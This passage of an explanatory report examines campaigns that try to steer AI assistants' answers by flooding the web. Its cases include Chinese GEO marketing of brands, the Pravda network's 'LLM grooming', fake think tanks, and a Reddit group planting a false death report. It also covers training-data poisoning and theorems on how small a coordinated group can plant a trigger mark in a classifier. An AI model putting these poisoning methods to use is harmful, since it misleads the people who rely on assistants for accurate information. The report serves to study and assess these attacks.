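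Ranked lists and answers to questions such as which brand to buy rose from 16% of the promotional articles on these accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025, mostly because new accounts published little else. Chinese assistants were adding web search over the same period. By 2026, about half of these articles' titles included the year and 63% promised a ranking. Such titles make an article look recent and match what a buyer is likely to ask.

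About 96% of the promotion for niche clients is for ordinary goods and services, whereas earlier studies of Chinese search spam mostly found gambling, counterfeits and unlicensed pharmacies. Promotion of ordinary products can still be harmful. Health products account for 17% and financial services for 14%. One page that an assistant cited advised patients with fatty livers to choose a brand with clear clinical data, named the client as an example, and told them to keep taking it.

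### A bicycle slogan

In June 2024 the network began promoting a bicycle brand, which Tang and colleagues do not name. By September 2026, 188 accounts had published 1,185 articles about it. Most were rankings, and many described road-bike makers as "one king and four queens", with the client as king. On Bilibili alone, the phrase appears in the titles of 254 articles.

In October 2026 the researchers asked nine assistants to rank road-bike brands. Wenxin, Baidu's assistant, repeated the client's slogan in two of its three answers. Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 had the client's name or the slogan in their titles. Gemini also repeated the claim, from one of the network's articles on Bilibili. Google's AI Overviews called an established rival the king and attributed the client's use of that title to commercial promotion.

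Wenxin cited a page from a network account on Baijiahao and a page on the website PCauto that shared a 2,630-character passage with it. One of Wenxin's two answers cited only the PCauto page. The researchers could not tell who had copied whom, or which page supplied the claim. The slogan is distinctive enough that the campaign very probably helped put it into the answers, but the study does not establish that the network coined it.

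Checking whether an answer matches its sources would not have helped here, because the cited pages really do call the brand king.

### What nine assistants cited

The team based nine product questions, including the bicycle question, on the titles of the network's articles. It put each question to nine assistants, usually three times, and tried to work out who had written the pages the assistants cited.

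Of the 1,580 cited pages that the team could retrieve, 4.5% met a strict definition, which counted only pages published by known network accounts. The share rose to 7.2% under an extended definition, which added pages whose title closely matched that of a network article for the same client or whose byline named a network account. It rose to 20% under a broad definition, which also included any page that mentioned the client. Genuine reviews count under the broad definition, so 20% is an upper limit for these questions. The two lower figures miss retitled copies on other sites.

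The table shows these shares for each assistant. Its last two columns come from a separate set of questions about other clients, on which Metaso gave too few answers to count.

| Assistant | Strict | Extended | Broad | Answers naming the client | Answers naming a leading brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% | – | – |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
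| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

Tang and colleagues conclude that every assistant they tested cites the network's articles. For ChatGPT, this holds only under the broad definition, which does not require a page to have any connection with the network. The overall figure under the strict definition, which counts only pages by known network accounts, depends heavily on Wenxin. Judging by the percentages, Wenxin cited about 60 of the roughly 70 such pages. They would make up only around 1% of the pages cited by the other eight assistants.

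Wenxin's high figure probably has much to do with its owner, Baidu, which also runs Baijiahao. Baijiahao received 27% of Wenxin's citations. Across Baijiahao and Bilibili, 453 of the analysed accounts had written about the clients in question, but the assistants cited only 17 of them. Baijiahao hosted 62 of the 453 accounts but 13 of the 17 cited, so the choice of platform seems to matter more than the number of accounts.

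The results may not describe the apps that most people now use. The team tested older ChatGPT and Gemini models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) through services for developers. It could not test Doubao, ByteDance's widely used assistant, because Doubao blocks access from outside mainland China.

### Whether the clients got named

A citation is of little use to a client unless the answer also mentions the client by name. For a second test, the researchers chose 14 clients with long-running campaigns and asked eight assistants one question about each client's type of product. The client's name appeared in 52% of the 334 answers, and the name of a leading brand outside the network appeared in 68%.

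The 334 results all come from the same 14 questions, so they are not independent. Once the researchers allowed for this, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The data were compatible with anything from the clients trailing by 37 percentage points to leading by 7.

The 52% figure also doesn't measure how much the paid campaigns helped the clients, because the study has no baseline for the same clients without a campaign, and some of them had genuine press coverage as well.

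The rates varied widely between products. In each of five categories, including exam preparation and home storage devices, at least 79% of answers named the client, compared with at most 17% in each of four others, including cat food and air conditioners. The number of articles a client had published over the previous year did not explain the difference. Its correlation with the naming rate was −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 14 clients. In a separate test with 40 other clients and three assistants, the correlation was −0.002.

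This is evidence that publishing more does not always increase influence, but it does not show that publishing has no effect. Every client in both tests had articles in the network, so the tests could not measure the effect of having any articles at all. The first few could matter a great deal and the next thousand hardly at all. The Cornell Tech experiment supports this possibility, since a single comment on a frequently retrieved page often sufficed. Brands that assistants tend to ignore may also buy more articles, which would hide a real effect.

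Answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page mentioned it, and 15% of the time otherwise. This difference may not be an effect of the articles, because a brand that is already well known tends to appear in both the search results and the answer, whether or not it has paid anyone.

Nick Koudas, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, offers a possible reason for the differences between products. MediaPost's *How Much Can Your Brand Manipulate ChatGPT Results?* quotes him arguing that a model's answers are harder to change on subjects it has a lot of information about. Tang and colleagues tested a related explanation, that a dominant brand crowds out the others, and found no clear support for it. They don't know what makes a category easier to influence.

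Two smaller tests fit Koudas's suggestion. When the team asked which GEO vendor was best, a question on which there is probably little independent writing, 21 of 25 answers named at least one vendor that the network promotes. When the team asked whether a stock-advice client was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that a regulator had penalised the client, even though the network had published articles defending it.

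### After the broadcast

China already had rules against much of this before the programme aired. Its Advertising Law requires advertising to be identifiable, and in 2024 regulators issued guidance applying this to unlabelled promotion online. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi (2026), in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, argue that GEO is not unlawful in itself, since a company may publish true information as often as it likes. But if a company invents a ranking, the authorities do not necessarily have to show that any assistant repeated it.

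On 30 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, began a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The launch notice, in a translation by GMT8 Press, lists malicious marketing through GEO as a form of "AI data poisoning". By July the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts and removed over six million items, according to the regulator's bulletin in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). These totals also cover unregistered models and missing AI labels, so they do not show how many cases involved GEO.

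The trade continued. Beijing Youth Daily found in June that vendors had reworded their offers, from promising to influence a model's answers to talking about making its understanding of a brand more accurate. On Bilibili, the number of network accounts publishing promotional articles each month did not fall after the broadcast.

CCTV's broadcast had used ranked lists as its example. The share of promotional articles on Bilibili with a ranking in the title fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while the share with a buyer's question in the title rose from 14% to 22%. The most obvious explanation is that the network was trying to avoid attention, but clients may have begun to order something else, or vendors may have noticed that other formats worked better with assistants. Of the 135 accounts that published enough before and after the broadcast to compare, 81 used fewer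 rankings afterward, although the median account changed little.

The bicycle campaign changed later and more suddenly. From March to August 2026, 87 of its 118 articles were still rankings. In the first days of September, 71 of 80 articles took other forms. Many of the new articles warned readers that rankings and AI answers were misleading, then explained the brand's "real" standing.

Tang and colleagues note that the switch coincided with a bulletin the regulator issued on 2 September, which they say names GEO marketing. The text in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) does not mention GEO or data poisoning. It covers false news, impersonation, harm to children and accounts that use AI software to pose as real people, among other things. The April notice did name GEO, yet the bicycle campaign kept publishing rankings for four months afterwards. A crackdown on fake accounts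 could still have worried whoever ran the campaign, but the bulletin is a weaker explanation for the switch than the study suggests. Tang and colleagues say their data cannot link the two.

China's industry has also drawn up voluntary standards for GEO. They cover how vendors measure results, write contracts and set prices, as well as manipulation, according to Pentzek (2026), in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*. On 17 October DeepSeek announced a search service for developers that it said would filter out GEO manipulation. The commentator Xun Kong (2026) notes in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* that announcing a filter does not mean it can recognise every attempt. Tang and colleagues tested DeepSeek's assistant after the announcement, and it cited the network least of the assistants they tested. Without earlier results to compare, it is unclear whether the filter contributed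 to this.

### Peptide sellers on Reddit

Companies have also tried this on Reddit, where moderators rather than a national regulator had to deal with it. The community r/biohackers discusses supplements, experimental drugs and ways to live longer. Its moderators say that companies selling peptides and hormone replacement therapy secretly posted there so that chatbots would pick up their claims, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and companies market some of them for unapproved uses or sell them on the grey market. A chatbot that repeats these sellers' claims could therefore do more harm than one that overrates an ordinary consumer product.

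The moderators banned new posts about both subjects. "Companies are using us for AEO", they wrote, referring to answer engine optimisation, another name for GEO. They also blamed a surge of interest in peptides and a flood of AI use in the community.

Their account is good evidence that sellers were trying to influence assistants, but it does not show that any assistant changed its advice. The ban turns away both sellers and customers, so moderators don't have to tell their posts apart. It may also leave a gap if sellers can still comment on older peptide threads.

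## Political, state and volunteer campaigns

Governments, political operatives and activists also publish material that assistants pick up. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of websites run from Moscow. The sites republish articles from Russian state media and claims from pro-Kremlin influencers, and do no reporting of their own.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, counted about 150 of these sites in March 2025. About 40 were in Russian, with web addresses that referred to regions of Ukraine, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In 2026 the count was nearly 300, according to the news site Decode39. In *AI and Data Voids* (2025), Sadeghi, who co-wrote NewsGuard's report on the network, put the sites' combined output at tens of thousands of articles a week. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation,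 mapped 182 domains that published about 3.6 million articles a year, according to a research summary by Sadeghi.

Few people seem to read the network's sites. One had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to traffic data cited by The Decoder. According to Meduza (2025), NewsGuard concluded that the network was trying to influence AI models rather than human readers. Researchers call this LLM grooming, which means flooding the web with claims so that models absorb them in training or retrieve them in searches.

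Some Russian propagandists do have this aim. Sadeghi reports that one of them, John Mark Dougan, said at a round table in Moscow in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan's remark does not show what the people behind the Pravda network intend. High output with few readers could have other causes, such as an attempt to rank in ordinary search results. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out that Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A contractor with that motive might publish as much as possible whether or not anyone read it.

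### One answer in three, or one in twenty

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading assistants had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. According to Ridl, the assistants debunked the claims in 48% of cases and declined to answer in 18%. Seven weeks later, Alyukov and colleagues tested four assistants and found that only 5% of the answers supported a false claim.

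| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
| Assistants | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok, Claude, Meta AI, Perplexity, Le Chat, Pi and You.com | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok |
| Claims | 15 that the network had spread | Five of NewsGuard's, three well-known ones and five obscure ones |
| Wording | Probably neutral, leading and malicious prompts in equal numbers | Neutral yes-or-no questions |
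| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | About a third | 21 (5%) |
| Answers that linked to the network | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

Much of the gap probably comes from how the prompts were worded. In a 2024 audit, NewsGuard put each false story to each assistant in three ways: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the story was true, and a request from a "malign actor" who wanted help spreading it. NewsGuard presumably used the same method in the 2025 audit, because three prompts on each of 15 stories to ten assistants would give exactly that audit's 450 answers.

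One of the false stories was that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. NewsGuard asked ten assistants why Zelensky had banned it, and six accepted the premise, according to The Daily Declaration (2025). Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and told the assistants to begin with "yes" or "no", then explain the answer and list their sources. Their question requires an assistant to check the claim, whereas NewsGuard's assumes the ban happened and asks only for a reason.

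If the assistants had repeated the claims in only 5% of their answers to NewsGuard's neutral prompts, they would have needed to repeat them in about 48% of their answers to the other two kinds to reach one third overall. A rate that high is quite possible when a prompt assumes or requests a falsehood. Answers to the malicious prompts are also weak evidence about the Pravda network, because an assistant that writes propaganda on request may never have encountered the network's pages.

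However, wording can't explain everything. Both teams asked, in the same neutral words, whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump. Four of the ten assistants NewsGuard tested answered yes and cited articles from the network, according to UNITED24 Media. The claim came from a staged video by Storm-1516, a separate Russian influence operation.

Some of the remaining difference may be due to the choice of assistants, since NewsGuard's figure includes six that Alyukov and colleagues left out. Sadeghi gives examples of three of these, Le Chat, You.com and Meta AI, repeating Russian falsehoods. The time between the tests may also matter, because NewsGuard's report got wide coverage and companies could have blocked the network's sites before the second test. Sadeghi reports that in another NewsGuard audit in May, some assistants had stopped citing the network but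 still repeated the same stories from other Russian propaganda sites.

The choice of claims also lowered the later figure. Three of the 13 questions, including one on whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, concerned stories that major news organisations had debunked at length. None of the 96 answers to those questions linked to the Pravda network.

Alyukov and colleagues asked all their questions in English, which probably also lowered the rate. Sadeghi describes a NewsGuard test in seven languages, where assistants did worse in Russian, Chinese and Spanish. Other researchers found that assistants were especially likely to cite the network in Finnish, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Gaelic, where fewer reliable sources compete with it.

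The teams also disagree about scoring. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard's results do have a separate category for debunked claims, so the dispute must be about how it classified individual answers. Outsiders can't check this because NewsGuard, unlike Alyukov's team, did not publish its full set of prompts or its scoring rules.

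Neither figure measures the Pravda network's influence. A third of 450 is about 150 false answers, but only 56 answers of any kind linked to the network, so at least about 90 false answers did not. In the later study, 17 of the 21 false answers had no such link. Gemini alone gave 14 of the 21 and never cited the network. An assistant can read a page without citing it, but it can also learn the same claim from the state media that the network copies. It might have given the same false answer without the network, and neither audit had a comparison that could rule this out.

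### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links they found to data voids. They reasoned that if the network had groomed the assistants successfully, its pages would appear in answers to all kinds of questions. Instead, all 34 links appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Reliable outlets had published little or nothing on these subjects, so the assistants drew on the network's pages.

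The pattern is clear, but all 34 links came from five of the 52 combinations of assistant and question. Copilot produced 28 of them in response to four questions, and Grok produced the other six in response to the question about the effigy. The team put each question to each assistant eight times, and the repeated answers were usually much alike, so the links amount to fewer than 34 independent observations.

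Only four of the 34 answers used the links to support a false claim. The other 30 rejected the claim, and one of them warned readers that a Pravda site was known for disinformation. Ten presented the network's articles as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives an invented story undeserved credibility.

Sadeghi also thinks that assistants fail mainly where reliable information is scarce. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre of civilians in Bucha, which journalists had covered thoroughly, every assistant except the Chinese model DeepSeek correctly attributed it to Russia. The disagreement is therefore about whether a campaign deliberately targets poorly covered topics or only happens to publish on them.

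The best example in NewsGuard's favor is Jepp Hansen, a fictitious Danish pilot. After a Russian attack on Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media reported that Hansen had died there while training Ukrainian forces. You.com and Meta AI repeated the story. Searches for the name had previously found only an obscure 19th-century Danish immigrant to America. Whoever made up the name also created the data void, as Thomas Germain did with the hot-dog championship.

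Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids on purpose, but they doubt that the Pravda network does so. It translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not the Western press has covered the subject, and they would expect a campaign aimed at voids to concentrate on obscure claims. But a publisher of 10,000 articles a day could fill some voids without targeting them, because it covers so many subjects. Even if most of the articles compete with good reporting and have no effect, the few that have no competition can still reach an assistant.

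Their strongest argument is that most people will rarely get a false answer, because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the assistant would have to miss the problem. NewsGuard can fairly reply that people who have just seen a rumour do ask specific and loaded questions about it, and that they most need a correct answer. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often this happens. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the question, because it sells AI companies a service that supplies debunked claims.

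Later tests suggest that assistants have got better at handling loaded questions. In an informal check published by UTS (2025), an Australian university, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both the effigy story and the Truth Social story. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a larger test that used NewsGuard's fact-checks. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. NPR asked several assistants why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and all of them corrected the premise, as did Google's AI Overview. This kind of question had fooled six of ten assistants a year earlier, although reliable reports about the shelling of a UNESCO World Heritage Site are easy to find.

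Language models still have trouble with obscure claims. In a 2026 audit, NewsGuard asked Claude about a report, supposedly by Human Rights Watch, that 450 Ukrainians a month were dying in the Tisza river while fleeing the draft. Eleven Pravda sites had spread the story, and Claude apparently repeated it, according to Decode39. No evidence supports the number, and Ukrainian officials had counted 70 deaths on all the country's borders in four years.

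### Pravda pages in training data

Audits of assistants' answers mostly detect material retrieved from the web. Blocking a website from assistants' web searches would not undo any training on its articles. Many developers train models on text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports that the archive held 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

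The site publishes a list of its pages, which makes them easy to collect for crawlers, the programs that copy the web. Many ordinary sites publish such a list to help search engines find them, so it is only weak evidence of an attempt to reach AI models.

Common Crawl releases a new collection of roughly two billion pages each month, so 40,000 pages are about one in 50,000 of even a single release. They could still be harmful, since DFRLab cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. But the archive only shows what developers could have used. Developers remove duplicates and filter out low-quality pages before training, and they don't publish lists of what is left.

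DFRLab therefore tested whether a model could recite archived propaganda. The researchers used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that continues a text instead of answering questions. They gave it the opening of an article and checked whether it produced the rest. They used propaganda from outside the Pravda network because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

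| Material | In Common Crawl? | Could the model recite it? |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | The model is too old for a test |
| A 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies | Yes, almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
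| News pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms | Empty pages in the sample checked | No |
| Press releases distributed through Glassbridge sites | Yes | Yes, in several cases |

The number of archived pages did not predict whether Llama could recite the text. It could recite an RT article with 17 copies but nothing from a site with nearly 10,000 pages. One reason could be that recitation depends on how often the same text appears in a model's training data, and RT's article may also have appeared in many other places. The archived Glassbridge news pages contained no articles because the pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl's software does not run.

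DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data and that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew" future answers. The recited article supports the first conclusion only for RT and one older model. The experiment does not establish the second, because a model that can complete an RT article may also have been trained on a dozen articles debunking it, and further training shapes which claims it presents as true. However, 10,000 pages could still influence a model's answers even if it cannot recite any of them.

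To show that training on the propaganda had changed a model's ordinary answers, researchers would need to compare the model with a similar one trained without it. DFRLab, NewsGuard and Alyukov's team did not do this. The Pravda network's pages are in the archive, but nobody has shown that a model can recite them, and no published test shows that training on them has changed what an assistant tells people.

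### Two fake think tanks

Other campaigns have put more effort into looking credible. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely belonged to people in Russia. The account holders had used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, which called itself an "expert community" based in Israel and claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts.

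The institute published an index of national sovereignty that flattered Russia and harsh reports on France, Germany and the European Union, alongside real scholarship by other people. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong names. One, on migration governance, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. The institute maintains that it operates in Israel and publishes original research, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation*. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute, but could not determine their connection to the Russian accounts.

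The operators copied articles that were presumably mostly accurate, but lied about who had written them and used the articles' prestige to support their site's index. This might mislead an assistant that judges a source by its footnotes and job titles. But OpenAI reports no effect on any assistant's answers, and nothing in its account shows that the operators sought one. They used ChatGPT as a writing tool. Their posts typically drew few views, although the related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

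The Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which started publishing in the same month, is a clearer example of a think tank built for AI assistants. A small notice on its website discloses that an American firm, Piro, created it for the Israeli government's advertising agency. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Piro received $900,000 and that Piro's website offers to write "content engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility". According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, the institute's site published about a hundred reports in nine days, totaling more than half a million words, none with a named author.

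Many of the reports' titles are questions that a person might ask an assistant, such as what caused the displacement of Palestinians in 1948. The Chinese marketing accounts used the same technique for cat food and road bikes. The reports have footnotes and a neutral tone, and some contradict the Israeli government. One calls foreign funding of universities a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents, although Israel's prime minister has promoted that theory. The deception is therefore mainly in the selection of evidence and the appearance of an independent institute, which makes the site harder to fact-check than one that publishes a made-up story about a dead pilot.

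Nobody has published a test of whether the Hanover reports changed any answers. There is somewhat more evidence about an earlier Israeli campaign, for which a firm connected with Brad Parscale, Trump's former campaign manager, built nine websites. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that the team first tested its pages on its own imitation AI platform to see what the software would pick up. Drop Site later found assistants citing the nine sites without mentioning who had paid for them, Responsible Statecraft reports. Responsible Statecraft says Copilot and Gemini "trained on" the sites, but a citation shows only that the assistant retrieved the page.

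### One man's election guide

The Ballot Brief, a website about the American midterm elections of November 2026, had much clearer success in getting assistants to cite it. The Washington Post found that ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers to election questions and Copilot in 75%. Werdmuller (2026) quotes these results in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* and reports that one man, Ben Torres Ezrick, runs the site and produces its content with AI. Torres Ezrick was previously chief marketing officer of Rumble, a video platform popular with the American right.

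The site gathered basic facts about candidates that are otherwise spread over many official websites and change often. Assistants handle such facts badly. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, and mentioned a state's election website in only 39.4% of its responses. A site with a tidy page on each politician is easy for an assistant to use. It also helped that AI let one person cover many politicians, and the reference-work format probably made the pages look reliable, but the Post's figures can't separate these effects.

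The Post found that the site wrongly credited Senator Jon Husted of Ohio with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the error. The site had also merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one. These look like mistakes made by unsupervised software. Werdmuller worries that the site may lean right because of Torres Ezrick's background, but gives no example. The figures of 22% and 75% count citations, so they show that the site's owner would have been in a good position to influence what the assistants said about candidates, but not that the site did so.

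Claude at first relied on voter guides from established non-profit groups, but in the Post's second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief too. An assistant that does well in one test may do worse within a few weeks, because its search results can change while the model stays the same.

### A fake video before an election

On 20 October 2026, two weeks before those elections, an X account posted a video that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated, and more than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, the group behind the staged effigy video, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

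The next morning, NewsGuard asked assistants whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview repeated the false claim. The AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the claim.

The question was awkward because a video making the accusation did exist, but the accusation was fabricated. An honest answer had to say so, since "yes" alone would have misled voters.

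The assistants repeated the false claim mainly because it was new. For the first day, reporters had not published an authoritative rebuttal, which left a data void like the one after the Sutherland Springs shooting in 2017. The number of articles hardly mattered. The video's wide circulation may have helped the claim reach search results, and a supposed witness speaking to a camera may have made it persuasive to people, but both would have mattered less if there had been a prominent correction. NewsGuard's test shows that three products failed about a day after the video appeared, but not how long they kept failing.

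The Council on Foreign Relations argues that assistants gave the claim more authority than a social media post and helped it reach a much broader audience. The first point is plausible, but there is no evidence for the second, because nobody has counted how many people asked an assistant about Talarico, and the video itself had a very large audience. The Council also acknowledges that Storm-1516 may not have been targeting assistants. The group had made a similar false accusation against Governor Tim Walz of Minnesota before the 2024 election, and a video that fools voters on X can also mislead a search tool without extra work.

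### The president and the rabies joke

Members of the Reddit community r/poisonai openly targeted AI systems by posting absurd falsehoods for AI companies' software to collect. The group started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. In June, members wrote that Trump had died of rabies on the 7th after Vice President JD Vance bit him. One post added that Vance had also died, aged 205.

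People who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether the president was dead got an AI-written summary above the results saying that Trump had died of rabies on 7 June, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). AdNews says only that this went on "for some time" and that the answer appeared to have been corrected when it published the article on 19 August. The false answer therefore lasted at most about ten weeks, and possibly much less.

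There may have been a data void about whether Trump was alive. News organisations publish thousands of articles about what a living president does, but almost none stating that the president is alive. A search for reports of Trump's death would have favoured pages that mentioned it, and members of r/poisonai had written some. Several people posting the same date and cause of death may have made the story look confirmed. AdNews does not report how many posts there were, though, and repetition may not have been necessary, since the glue in Google's pizza recipe came from a single comment.

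The posts came from a forum whose name states its purpose, so they did not benefit from an authoritative source. The summary left out the details that made the joke obvious, such as a 205-year-old vice president, which would have stopped any reader from believing the post. DuckDuckGo's users saw only one plain sentence with a date and a cause of death.

Reddit told AdNews that it had not acted against r/poisonai because the group's content was "clearly satire" and so did not generally break the rules against misleading posts. Reddit's filters look for fake accounts and coordinated deception, and had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. But members of r/poisonai can be real people who say openly what they are doing, in which case moderators have no false identities to expose. A search engine could avoid the group's jokes by ignoring r/poisonai, as long as members don't post them elsewhere.

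## How many participants or documents it takes

The Reddit group behind the rabies joke had 46,000 followers, while Thomas Germain fooled three products with one article. Size alone does not determine a group's influence, which could also depend on its share of the data a system uses, the absolute number of items it contributes, or how little other material exists on the subject.

### A guarantee for small groups

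In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues worked out how large a group must be to steer a classifier, a program that assigns each record one of a fixed set of labels. Their example is a platform for freelancers whose software reads résumés and predicts each person's skills. Some freelancers agree to put the same small mark in their résumés and to label themselves with a chosen skill. They succeed if the software, after training on everyone's data, predicts that skill for résumés containing the mark.

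Write α for the group's share of all users. The success rate S(α) is the probability that the classifier gives the chosen label to a random person's record once someone has added the mark to it. The theorem guarantees that

S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] · [((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)] · ξ.

ξ is the rarity of the mark: at most this share of ordinary records contains it already. Δ measures how strongly those ordinary marked records point to some other label. It is the largest gap, over all marked records, between the probability of the most likely label and that of the chosen one. ε measures how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one, from 0 for a perfect classifier to 0.5 for a useless one. With ε = 0, the guarantee simplifies to

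S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] · Δ · ξ.

Suppose the group supplies 1% of a million records and Δ = 1, the worst case. If the mark appears in 0.01% of the other 990,000 records, 99 ordinary records carry it, compared with the group's 10,000. The guaranteed success rate is then 1 − 99/10,000, or about 99%. If the mark appears in 1% of the other records, 9,900 of them carry it and the guaranteed rate falls to 1%. The group might still do much better, since the theorem gives only a minimum.

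Rarity matters because a good classifier classifies a marked record based on the other marked records in its training data, however many unmarked ones there are. If the platform added nine million unmarked résumés to the first example, the group's share would fall from 1% to 0.1%, but the group would still have 10,000 marked records against 99 from everyone else, and the guarantee would still be 99%. We therefore can't conclude much from the group's share of all the data without knowing how much of the rest concerns the same thing.

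The same formula gives the group size needed to guarantee 90% success. With Δ = 1, 0.1% of users are enough if the mark appears in 0.01% of ordinary records, but about 9% are needed if it appears in 1%. A somewhat imperfect classifier lowers the guarantee only slightly, from 99% to 98.8% in the example when ε = 0.1.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 real résumés. The classifier was a small language model, and the mark was an unusual dash inserted every 20 words. When members could change both text and label, altering fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés was enough for consistent success.

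Members who could not change labels had a harder time. They could add the dash only to résumés that already had the chosen skill, and they had to alter about 10% of those, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset, before the model listed the skill among its predictions. Even then, the skill was not reliably the top prediction. People who can rate an assistant's replies but not write them are in a similar position.

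Recruiting members is a separate problem, since people may benefit from a campaign without joining it. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, taking part has a cost c, and outsiders get a fraction γ of the members' benefit. A person gains by joining only if the group's success rate, S(α), exceeds c/(1 − γ). If the cost is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, nobody has a selfish reason to join until the group already succeeds 40% of the time. Above that rate, the group can sustain itself. Companies and governments can avoid the problem by paying people to write.

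### Members who get it wrong, and groups that collide

The theorem assumes that every member carries out the plan correctly. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with members who used the wrong character, put it in the wrong place or chose a random label. For groups supplying 0.5% of the résumés, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 60% at the highest error rates when members got both the character and the label wrong. It fell only slightly when they got just the character wrong.

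A group with 0.25% of the résumés and a 10% error rate did better than one with 0.5% and a 40% error rate. With 20,000 training résumés, the smaller group had about 45 correct members and 5 mistaken ones, while the larger had about 60 correct and 40 mistaken. The larger group did worse despite having more correct members, so the mistakes must have done harm rather than merely wasted effort. The model probably treated the wrong characters as versions of the right one, so the mistaken résumés worked against the correct ones.

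*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), an earlier study by three of the same researchers, found something similar. Two groups that wanted different labels could interfere with each other even when they used different characters, because the model treated the two unusual characters as similar. When both groups used the same method to push different labels, both lost some of their effect. Groups that wanted the same label did not noticeably hurt each other.

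Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the theorem to this situation. For an ideal classifier, the guarantee for one group becomes

S ≥ 1 − ξ · Δ · (1 − A)/α − ω · (A − α − β)/α,

where A is the combined share of all the groups, β is the share of other groups that want the same label, and ω is the largest share of any other group's records that contains this group's mark. Suppose a rival as large as the group in the first example wants a different label. If the rival never uses the group's mark, the guarantee stays at 99%. If 10% of the rival's records contain the mark, it drops to 89%, and if all of them do, the guarantee disappears.

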